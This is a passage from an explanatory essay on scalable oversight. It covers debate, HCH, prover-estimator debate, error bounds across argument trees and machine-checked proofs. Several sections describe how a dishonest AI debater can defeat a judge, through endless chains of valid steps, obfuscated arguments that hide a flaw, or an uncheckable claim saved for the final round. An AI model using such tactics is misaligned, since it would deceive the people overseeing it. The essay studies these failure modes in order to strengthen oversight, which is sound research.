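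Some loops have no consistent answers. One example is a card with "The sentence on the back is true" on the front and "The sentence on the front is false" on the back. If the front is true, so is the back, which makes the front false. If the front is false, so is the back, which makes the front true.

### Endless trees without loops

Banning repeated questions doesn't solve the problem. In a discussion with Rohin Shah, Abram Demski imagined a debater who argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 + 2 must be one less. The debater can then argue that 2 + 3 = 6 because 2 + 4 = 7, that 2 + 4 = 7 because 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. Every step is valid and no claim appears twice, but every claim is false. Algorithmic debugging wouldn't help, because at each level it would find a wrong child and move down, never reaching a wrong leaf or an invalid step.

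Philosophers have long argued about whether a chain of reasons like this can justify a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists require chains that end, at least some coherentists accept chains that loop, and infinitists require chains that go on forever without repeating. A common objection to infinitism is that people could construct an endless chain for any claim and another for its negation. The pattern in Demski's chain, for example, also supports the right answer: 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 + 3 = 5, because 2 + 4 = 6, and so on. Infinitists may be able to defend their theory of justification against this objection, but an endless chain can't guarantee that its first claim is true.

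An endless tree can also leave its questions without any consistent answers. Yablo's *Paradox without Self-Reference* describes an infinite sequence of sentences, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each of which states that every later sentence is untrue. Suppose S₅ is true. Then S₆ and every sentence after it are untrue. But S₆ states only that the sentences after it are untrue, so S₆ is true, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any sentence in the sequence, so none of them can be true. But if they are all untrue, then every sentence after S₁ is untrue, which is what S₁ states, so S₁ is true, which is again a contradiction.

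No sentence here refers to itself or to an earlier one, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* discusses whether the sequence is circular in some less obvious way. If we treat "Is S₅ true?" as a question whose children are the same question about each later sentence, the rule for every parent is clear. Its answer is "yes" if every child's answer is "no", and "no" otherwise.

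The paradox disappears if the sequence ends. With ten sentences, S₁₀ is true because no later sentence can make it false. S₁ through S₉ are all false, because each implies that S₁₀ is untrue. The answer at the leaf, S₁₀, therefore determines every answer above it.

### What the induction requires

The induction works if the tree is well-founded, meaning that every downward path reaches a leaf after finitely many steps. If the root of such a tree were wrong and every step were valid, algorithmic debugging would keep moving down to a wrong child until it reached a wrong leaf. So if every step is valid and every leaf is correct, the root is correct too.

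Every path in a tree can end even if the tree's depth has no limit. For example, the claim that, for every n, the first n odd numbers add up to n² has one child for each n. The child for n = 5 is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, which follows from the claim for n = 4 because 16 + 9 = 25. The claim for n = 4 follows from the one for n = 3, and so on down to the leaf, 1 = 1². Every path in this tree ends, but there is no longest path, because the branch for n is about n steps long.

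A tree can have this shape only if some question has infinitely many children. If every question has finitely many children and every path ends, the whole tree is finite. To prove this result, known as König's lemma, suppose the tree is infinite. The root then has infinitely many descendants but only finitely many children, so at least one child has infinitely many descendants. Repeating the argument from that child onward gives a path that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that every path ends.

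People can ask only finitely many subquestions about each question, so any real tree in which every path ends is finite, and the original proof covers it. The proof doesn't require knowing the tree's depth in advance. The tree may still be far too large to explore.

### Proving that a tree ends

The usual way to prove that every path ends is to assign each question a whole number, 0 or more, and show that every child's number is smaller than its parent's. A path that starts at a question with the number m can then have at most m steps. For example, when Alice and Bob argue about how many primes are below 2ⁿ, each split halves the range in dispute, so they reach a single number after n rounds. VERIFY-RL's requirement that each subproblem be strictly easier than its parent serves the same purpose.

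The quantity must also be one that can't shrink forever. *Epistemic Foundationalism and Aristotle's Principle of the Absolute* (2010) recounts a point by the logician Evert Willem Beth that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have a smallest member, but the integers as a whole don't. In Demski's chain, the second number in each sum grows from 2 to 3 to 4. Its negative shrinks at each step, but −2, −3, −4 and so on never reach a smallest value.

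Rafael Harth's measure of how difficult a statement is to verify has a similar problem, because it can be any positive number. If a person can directly verify statements with a difficulty of 1 or less, a chain of statements with difficulties of 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on gets easier at every step but never reaches a statement they can directly verify. To rule this out, the difficulty would have to fall by at least some fixed amount at each step.

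Whole numbers aren't enough for the tree about odd numbers, because the root's number would have to be larger than every n. Mathematicians use ordinals for such cases. Ordinals continue beyond the whole numbers, but a sequence of them still can't decrease forever.

Questions in ordinary language rarely have a measure like this. To decide whether £600 is a fair price for her room in Bali, Maria might ask what similar rooms cost. She would then have to ask which rooms count as similar, and perhaps which differences between rooms should affect a fair price. That last question would bring her back to what is fair. Word count wouldn't work as the measure, because "What is fair?" is shorter than any of these questions and no easier to answer.

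Estimated effort is probably the best substitute. PaperBench splits requirements until each one has an estimated grading time of under 15 minutes for an expert. Its trees were written out in full beforehand, so it was clear that they ended. Someone who splits questions while answering them can only guess how much splitting remains, and a question that looked small may turn out to be larger than its parent.

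### HCH as an infinite tree

In Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), HCH consists of a man called Hugh and a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, asked how the chain of imitations could end. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh will pass it on too. Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that this would produce an infinite chain of copies, none of which does any work. He suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only questions that are too complicated. Hugh could also pass down each question with a record of the questions above it, so that his copies could notice loops, and a copy that got stuck could say so. Kennaway proposed a stricter rule that Hugh may ask the machine only questions "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense.

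Kennaway's rule would guarantee that every path ends, but Hugh would have to know which questions are smaller. Vaniver's strategy is easier to follow, but it works only if splitting a complicated question eventually produces questions that Hugh can answer.

If neither condition holds, HCH may not have a definite answer. Suppose Hugh is asked how many primes there are up to 20, passes the question on and repeats whatever reply he gets. "Eight" fits the definition, because an imitation of Hugh that hears "eight" will say "eight", but "nine" fits for the same reason. If Hugh instead adds one to the reply, no number fits.

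A reader called cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who hears it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined, even when Hugh's behavior is fully specified. He thought that people would have to do some work to rule out bad solutions, and shouldn't expect a method to find the good one without it. This is also a problem for defining the correct answer as whatever HCH would say. When Hugh passes a question q on unchanged, that definition becomes A(q) = H(q, A(q)), which may have many solutions or none.

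### Arguments that never bottom out

Demski wanted a case for debate that didn't depend on factored cognition. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he assumes instead that whenever an argument is bad, someone can explain why to the judge. He worried that a dishonest debater who had been caught would keep arguing, hoping to have the last word.

He therefore proposed that a debater should gain 1 point for a reply that convinces the judge, but lose 2 points if the opponent then refutes it. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent refutes every lie if the debate continues. If the penalty were only 1 point, each lie would gain 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points on average, so debaters would have a reason to lie. With a penalty of 2, the average is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and a debater with no honest reply does better to concede.

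Shah thought that honesty would also be a stable strategy under ordinary win-or-lose scoring, but he acknowledged that his reasoning needed an extra assumption to ensure that arguments end. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes the honest debater from the dishonest one, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski accepted this and wrote in a note added to his essay that if a dishonest player can argue forever, "we have bigger problems". He would still rather assume that misleading replies are harder to find during training, instead of assuming that they sometimes don't exist.

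Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether an honest debater with a finite tree is sure to win. Shah argued that every challenge takes the debate one level closer to a leaf. But Demski's debater, who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, doesn't challenge anything. He admits that he can't say which of his opponent's claims is wrong, presents his own argument and asks her what is wrong with it. In this example anyone can see that 2 + 3 isn't 6, but in a debate about a hard question the judge may not be able to spot such an error, and following his argument will never lead to a leaf.

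Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work and would let the honest debater's argument reach its leaves if the debate were long enough. But he pointed out that a limit of N rounds would be enough only if every question had a tree at most N levels deep, and he presumed that this isn't true.

Shah was right to treat termination as a separate assumption. Every step in Demski's chain is valid, so checking the steps more carefully cannot replace that assumption.

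### Paying to go deeper

Barnes and Christiano had to deal with loops when they designed rules for debates between people. If they chose at random which debater decided where the debate went next, a dishonest debater could repeat the same question and return to it whenever he was chosen. The debate might then go on indefinitely without reaching a question that the judge could understand.

Suppose an honest debater needs ten moves to get from the root to a leaf, and she has a 50% chance of winning each round. If her opponent can only hold the debate where it is when he wins, she needs 20 rounds on average. But if he can return it to the root question each time, she has to win ten rounds in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average.

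Their solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept the deduction. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

The fee gives debaters a reason to stop even when no quantity shrinks at each step. If winning is worth 1 point and the fee is 0.05, a debater who plans ahead has no reason to incur it more than 20 times, whatever the questions are about. But the fee also applies to the honest debater. If her argument is 30 levels deep, she could lose 1.5 points in fees by following it to a leaf, more than she would gain by winning. A lower fee would let her finish, but would also let her opponent loop for longer.

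### Cutting a tree off

A simpler way to make sure a tree ends is to limit its depth. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, the depth limit fell by one with each new round. When it reached zero, the judge had to decide whether the last claim was better with or without the objection to it.

Every path then ends, but the last question on it may be a leaf only because the debaters ran out of rounds. Suppose Alice and Bob are arguing about the number of primes below 2⁴⁰, and the limit is 10 rounds instead of the 40 they need. After ten splits, the disputed range still contains about a billion numbers, tens of millions of them prime. If Alice's original total was too high by one, her count for this range may also be too high by one. The judge can't tell and has to guess. All the steps above are valid, so if the judge wrongly accepts her count, her wrong total will be accepted at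 the root. The round limit satisfies line 1 of the induction, which requires the tree to end, but it can violate line 2, which requires the leaves to be correct.

A debate gives the judge more evidence if it ends before the rounds run out. Barnes and colleagues told the judge that if a debater conceded an objection when there were rounds left to challenge it, the concession was evidence that the objection was good. At a depth of zero, the debaters can't challenge anything, so their silence isn't evidence. A dishonest debater who knows when the debate will end can also save his least defensible claim for the last round. Ending the debate at random, as in Demski's version, makes this riskier, but one debater still makes a final claim that the other can't challenge.

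Iterated amplification also has a cut-off. After k rounds of training, the model can at best imitate a tree of people k levels deep. The people at the bottom have only the untrained model's random answers to help them, so they have to answer every question that reaches them on their own, including any that are too hard for them.

How much a cut-off matters depends on how quickly questions become easy. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That would take about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass along pointers to material too long to read, but said most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

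The person at the cut-off can answer "unresolved" instead of guessing, as Vaniver's suggestion allows, and the parent can return "unresolved" too unless the other answers settle the question. For example, if Maria's flights cost £2,100, she knows her trip will cost more than £2,000 even if nobody has looked up the price of the room. With this rule, a cut-off can't cause a wrong answer at the root, though it may leave the root question unanswered.

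## What remains of the guarantee when some checks are wrong or missing

When the people checking a tree sometimes make mistakes, the induction no longer guarantees that the root answer is correct, but it still limits how likely that answer is to be wrong. This limit holds if the tree is finite, its questions are well-posed and its words keep their meaning.

### Adding up the doubts

The doubt about a claim is one minus the probability that it is correct. If Maria is 98% sure that her flights cost £900, her doubt is 2%. For a decomposition step, the claim is that the step is valid.

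If the root is wrong, at least one leaf is wrong or at least one step is invalid. The doubt at the root therefore can't be greater than the probability that the tree contains a flaw. For two items with doubts d₁ and d₂, that probability is d₁ + d₂ minus the probability that both are flawed, so it is at most d₁ + d₂. Adding the other items one at a time gives

doubt(root) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

where n counts every leaf and every step. If Maria's doubts about the flights, the room and everything else are 2%, 1% and 5%, and nobody doubts the addition, the doubt about her total is at most 8%.

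This bound holds whether or not the errors are related. If all three prices come from the same outdated website, they will tend to be wrong together, and the doubt about the total will be less than 8%. It reaches 8% only if no two errors occur together and any one of them makes the total wrong.

If the errors are independent, we can multiply instead. The chance that nothing is wrong is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ),

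which for Maria is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 92.2%. The doubt about her total is then at most 7.8%.

An unchecked item still belongs in the sum, with whatever doubt people had about it beforehand. This is easy to forget when grading only the leaves, as PaperBench does, but leaving the decomposition steps out of the sum treats every one of them as certainly correct.

### A tree with 2,047 items

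The doubts add up quickly in a large tree. If every question above the leaves has two children and the tree is ten levels deep, it has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 steps, or 2,047 items in all.

| Reliability of each item | Chance that nothing is wrong, if errors are independent | Minimum reliability of the root, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 1 in a billion | 0% |
| 99.9% | 13% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 81% | 80% |
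| 99.999% | 98% | 98% |

If we bound the error at the root by adding up the error rates of all 2,047 items, guaranteeing 95% reliability requires an error rate of at most 5% divided by 2,047 for each item, which is about 0.0024%, or one error in 41,000 items. Each further level roughly doubles the number of items and so halves the allowed error rate.

Knowing that the errors are independent raises the permitted error rate only from 0.0024% to 0.0025%, because errors this rare seldom occur together.

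### Why these bounds can be far too pessimistic

Errors that share a cause can do much less damage than the table suggests. Suppose all 2,047 checks rely on one reference book, which has a 1% chance of being wrong throughout, and nothing else can go wrong. Each check is still 99% reliable, but the chance that the whole tree is free of errors is 99% instead of one in a billion.

Both formulas also count any flaw in the tree as a failure, although a tree with a wrong leaf or an invalid step can still have a correct root.

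Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) previously used both formulas to estimate confidence in safety arguments, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* they no longer recommend them for general use. One reason is that the calculated confidence falls at every level, so it is always very low at the top. Another is that it hardly depends on the argument itself. Two trees with the same number of items and the same doubts get the same score, even if one has three separate tests supporting a claim and the other has three claims that all have to be true.

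Their new method starts after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with any objections. The reviewers then choose a formula for each step based on why that step has several subclaims.

In one example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim is in doubt only when both fail, so the engineers multiply the doubts (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and get 99.5% confidence. Multiplying the confidences would have given 85.5%, wrongly implying that a second kind of evidence makes the claim less likely.

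If the subclaims cover separate cases, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they have handled these. The weighted average is 90.5%.

Multiplying confidences is still right when each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week requires someone to detect a new kind of cyberattack (48%), then revise the safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Each figure is conditional in this way, so the chance that all three steps succeed is their product, about 22%. The three chances of failure add up to 115%, so their sum gives no useful lower bound on the chance of success.

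The choice of formula matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby apply each one to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their errors may be related in any way | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and their errors are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
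| Each builds on the ones before it | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95%, where the last two assume that the earlier subclaims hold | 76.1% |
| They cover separate cases, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their errors are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

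With this method, adding evidence can lower the calculated confidence. In the unreachable-code example, Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the engineers' confidence that the two kinds of evidence are adequately independent. If this is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% they had from testing alone. Adding the static analysis can't have made the tests any worse. The result drops because the formula treats all the evidence as worthless if independence fails.

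The weighted average gives the chance of coping with whichever case arises, but not the chance that the engineers are right about every case. Graydon and Holloway, who criticize such methods, point out that one very weak subclaim among 20 barely lowers the average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would already have rejected the weak subclaim when they judged whether the argument was sound. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on reviewers to catch a weakness that barely affects the average.

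In recursive evaluation, the parent answer often depends on every child answer, as when the number of primes up to 20 is computed as the sum of two counts. If we are 90% confident in each count, the average confidence is also 90%, but the chance that at least one count is wrong may be as high as 20%. Unless we know more about the errors, the only safe calculation for such a step is still to add the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the older formulas as a warning sign, since they are very sensitive to one weak subclaim or a large number of subclaims.

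### Voting on every step

One way to achieve a tiny error rate is to repeat each step and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

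MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then uses the winning position in the prompt for the next move.

A lead of k votes is much more reliable than a single answer. If the model is right with probability p, has only one wrong answer to choose from, and makes independent errors, the right answer wins with probability

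pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99.9% reliability per answer, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would give a 35% chance of no errors, and requiring a lead of three would give about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. In the tree with 2,047 items, if each item is 99% reliable, a lead of three would make the root at least 99.8% reliable under the same assumptions.

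The calculation worked in practice, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution at once failed beyond five or six disks.

Small steps are essential to this method. If each call had to produce hundreds of moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, so collecting enough matching votes would take a very large number of calls. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

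The model's errors were not completely independent. Most seemed random, and when Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict. These double errors were more common when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER discards such answers and asks again, because they are often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

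One step still took 18 votes before the right answer won. The disks on one peg were listed from bottom to top, and the model sometimes read the list backwards, mistaking the bottom disk (14) for the top one (2). It then illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two groups of wrong answers made this move but put disk 13 at opposite ends of the list, so MAKER counted them as different answers.

Voting increases the chance of error at any step where the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three selects it 77% of the time. One such step could make the run fail, even if the other million were easy. Asking again doesn't help much when all the answers rest on the same misreading of an ambiguous question, though Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt may make errors less alike.

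Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER the decomposition. Every prompt included a strategy of alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. So every step had exactly one correct answer, and correct steps were certain to solve the puzzle. They acknowledge that a short program could solve it too, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a known plan reliably.

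They also tried a version in which models propose ways to split a problem and then vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This is closer to recursive evaluation, but voting on decompositions shows only which one got the most votes. If the models all miss the same problem, as Maria's friends did when they forgot about the visa, an invalid step can win the vote.

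### When it is safe to reuse a result

Checking each result and retrying those that fail takes less computation than voting. The system keeps results that pass and builds on them, so a mistake near the end doesn't force it to start over. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this is reliable.

In their model, a task has N steps. At each one, the system generates a result and checks it, up to R times. It keeps the first result that passes, and gives up on the whole task if none does. Suppose each attempt fails the check with probability at most ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most α. The chance of finishing with every result correct is then at least

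[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

More attempts make ρᴿ smaller, so the system is less likely to get stuck, but they don't change α. Suppose half of a model's results are wrong, and the checker accepts every correct result and 2% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted results will be wrong, however many attempts the system allows. Over 100 steps, the chance that every accepted result is correct is about 14%.

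Voting differs from retrying until an answer passes because it compares answers. If the right answer is the most common one, each vote added to the lead makes the accepted answer more reliable. Retrying gives wrong answers more chances to pass, as well as right ones.

For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results can be wrong. Over 2,047 steps, the limit is 0.0025%, the same as for independent errors in the tree. These limits assume the worst case, where the system never recovers from a wrong result. A system that sometimes corrects its mistakes could reach the same guarantee with a less accurate checker.

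If the checker is accurate enough, retrying takes relatively few attempts. In an example with invented figures, Liu and colleagues allow up to 12 attempts at each of 100 steps. Half of all attempts fail the check, and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The chance of success is over 95%, and the system makes fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a possible 1,200.

But a more accurate check may take more work or reject more good results. For example, we can make a check stricter by running it many times on the same result and accepting only if every run approves, but with enough runs even a correct result will rarely pass. Liu and colleagues show that requiring a majority instead can keep the error rate low without rejecting nearly everything, as long as the runs make independent errors and are more likely to approve correct results than wrong ones.

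The system should also pass on only what it has checked. If a checker confirms that there are four primes up to 10, later steps can safely use that number but not the reasoning behind it, which may have included 9 and left out 2.

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test these guarantees. In one, models solved pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, so a wrong answer to the first didn't have to affect the second. Another measured how often at least one of 32 attempts at an arithmetic problem was right. On adding three-digit numbers in base 7, a small model's success rate rose from 8% with one attempt to 98% with 32. On multiplying numbers of seven or more digits in base 7, the success rate stayed at zero. Retrying helps only if the model sometimes gets the right answer and a checker can identify it.

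### Checking only a sample

People often can't check every item even once. Suppose one of the 2,047 items in the tree is flawed and someone checks 100 chosen at random. The chance of finding the flaw is 100/2,047, or about 5%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check 1,945 items.

If 3% of the items were flawed, 100 random checks would miss them all only about 5% of the time. So if the checks find nothing, the true flaw rate is probably below 3%. But 3% of this tree is 61 items, and a single flawed item can make the root wrong.

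Sampling works much better when a conclusion stays true despite a few mistakes. Suppose 1,400 of 2,047 people answered yes to a survey, and someone concludes that most people said yes. For that to be false, at least 377 of the yes answers would have to be wrong, and 100 random checks would almost certainly find one of them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks are enough only if an argument is small or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust.

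Debate was meant to avoid this limit by searching for the mistake instead of checking steps at random. But a search like Bob's, for the mistake in Alice's count of primes, works only if he knows at each split which half of the range she miscounted.

### Obfuscated arguments

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly establish that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder.

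The honest debater says RSA-2048 isn't prime. She runs a standard test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it is prime. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X except RSA-2048 itself. He chooses X so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be above or below it.

At least one of the dishonest debater's two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could always tell which part of a range contained the smaller factor, she could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,000 rounds. That would break the encryption that relies on such numbers. So she can only say that one of his claims must be wrong because her own argument is right.

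He can say the same about her proof. Whichever step the judge examines, one debater says it is correct, and the other says it probably is but that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof. A judge who looks at only a few steps will see no difference between the two proofs.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in her proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so the failure to find a mistake counts in her favour. They were more concerned about the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had more than 20 nodes each before the debaters had expanded half of them. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure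 of a detail to favour the honest side.

Their formal-logic example also shows how badly the usual ways of combining confidence can fail. Exactly one of the 1,024 leaf claims is false, so the chance that all of them are true is zero. But as far as anyone can tell, each claim is about 99.9% likely to be true. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance that all the claims are true, and averaging them gives 99.9%, although averaging isn't meant for such an argument.

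Adding the doubts gives the right answer here because the errors never occur together. Each of the 1,024 doubts is 1/1,024, so the total is 100%. The dishonest debater's argument is certain to contain one error, but the chance of it being at any given leaf is so small that nobody looking at a single leaf would notice it.

Debaters need to be able to say how claims are related. If a debater defends the false claim F with "A" and "if A, then F", an honest opponent who gives each a 50% probability seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters condition one answer on another. The opponent can then say that "A" has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the second claim has no chance of being true. This lets her say that the two claims can't both be true, but it doesn't show which one is false.

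Experts are especially exposed to this tactic because they often know an answer for reasons they can't put into steps. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see at once that a ball will speed up. This experience may justify 90% confidence in her answer without helping her find the mistake in an unfamiliar derivation. Barnes expected the same problem in iterated amplification, where a tree could include questions the model can't answer. People couldn't always distinguish such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

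Both debaters could instead write out their arguments in full and have a model check every step. This avoids the search for a flaw, but it works only for arguments short enough to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the opponent shouldn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

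1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then lists a few subclaims that support her answer.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the parent, the prover gains points if she predicted the right direction and loses points if she predicted the wrong one.
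4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the last level, a human judges the claim, and the prover gains or loses points by comparing the estimator's probability with that judgement.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains the factor. As far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. The estimator therefore assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, but assigns zero probability to all ten being true together.

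The prover can now pick a range and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 points, since the correct figure was 100%. One time in ten the factor is in that range and she loses 0.9 points, so her average gain is zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is, so obfuscation doesn't help her if she doesn't.

An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose her answer depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can still say that each is 90% likely and that one of them must be false. Her answer then seems to have no chance of being right, although each of his estimates is off by only ten percentage points. At the next level he can spread that error over ten more subclaims, so that each estimate is off by one point. The prover knows he is wrong, but she has less to win at each level by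 showing it.

To make up for this, the stakes rise in every round by a factor ρ, which the organisers choose in advance. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by up to a small amount changes the parent claim's probability by at most ρ times that amount. An honest prover can be sure of winning if her argument is ρ-stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies found that a drug works, and the parent claim is that a majority did. If two of the eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority. An estimator who wants to reject the parent claim therefore has to say that two of the eight are wrong. He doesn't know which two, so he gives each a 25% chance of being wrong. Lowering the probability of each of these subclaims by 25 points lowers the parent's by 100 points, so ρ is 4. If the parent claim were that all 12 studies found an effect, and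 all 12 had, he would only need to give each a 1/12 chance of being wrong, and ρ would be 12.

A small ρ makes training much more efficient. In a tree with 12 subclaims per step and three levels of splitting, random search would take about 12³, or 1,728, debates to find a single flaw once. With a ρ of 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to give a useful training signal, but with a ρ of 12 it loses this advantage.

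If an argument is less stable than the organisers allowed for, the method may reject it even when its answer is correct. This doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the estimator can still beat her on average without any assumption about stability.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs one with a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per step. This is 512 for three subclaims but about 69 billion for 12, so each step can have only a few subclaims. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

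Even when all the assumptions hold, the result applies only on average. A prover trained to the right equilibrium would answer nearly all questions correctly, but winning a particular debate wouldn't prove its answer correct. The analysis also assumes that the human's judgements at the last level are correct, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic human error among the open problems.

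Stability also favours scientific claims backed by many separate pieces of evidence, which can survive the loss of several, whereas the induction suits mathematical proofs. Every line of a proof may be essential, so a small doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The paper therefore suggests using prover-estimator debate for the uncertain evidence and having the debaters give machine-checkable proofs of any mathematical subclaims.

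## Machine-checked proofs, where the conditions are enforced by software

A computer can check every step of a formal proof because each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. Mathematicians write these proofs with programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used AI to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

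Nobody will read all 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on local checks. Lean meets the conditions of the induction better than any tree of ordinary questions does.

### How Lean enforces each condition

A person, a search program or a language model can write a Lean proof, but only Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, determines whether it is accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Nobody has to trust the tools that look for a proof, however complicated they are, as long as they write the proof out in a simple language that a small program can check.

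The kernel's rules ensure that steps are valid. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Let A be "there are 4 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20", and let B be "there are 8 primes up to 20". If f is a proof of "if A, then B" and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. The kernel only has to confirm that a proves exactly A. If a were instead a proof that there are 4 primes up to 10 and 5 from 11 to 20, the kernel would reject f(a), even though only one digit differs.

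The leaves of a Lean proof are axioms. Most proofs use at most three standard ones, and a command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier theorems. The list reveals any gap that an author has filled with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. The editor's blue check marks can miss such a gap because they cover only one step. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that they appear beside a theorem that has passed even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a "sorry".

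Types help make questions well-posed. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" or "statement", and Lean rejects formulas that mix types up, such as "7 implies 11". Bertrand Russell introduced types after he found a contradiction in the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Hales notes that in type theory, an expression like Russell's set is a syntax error.

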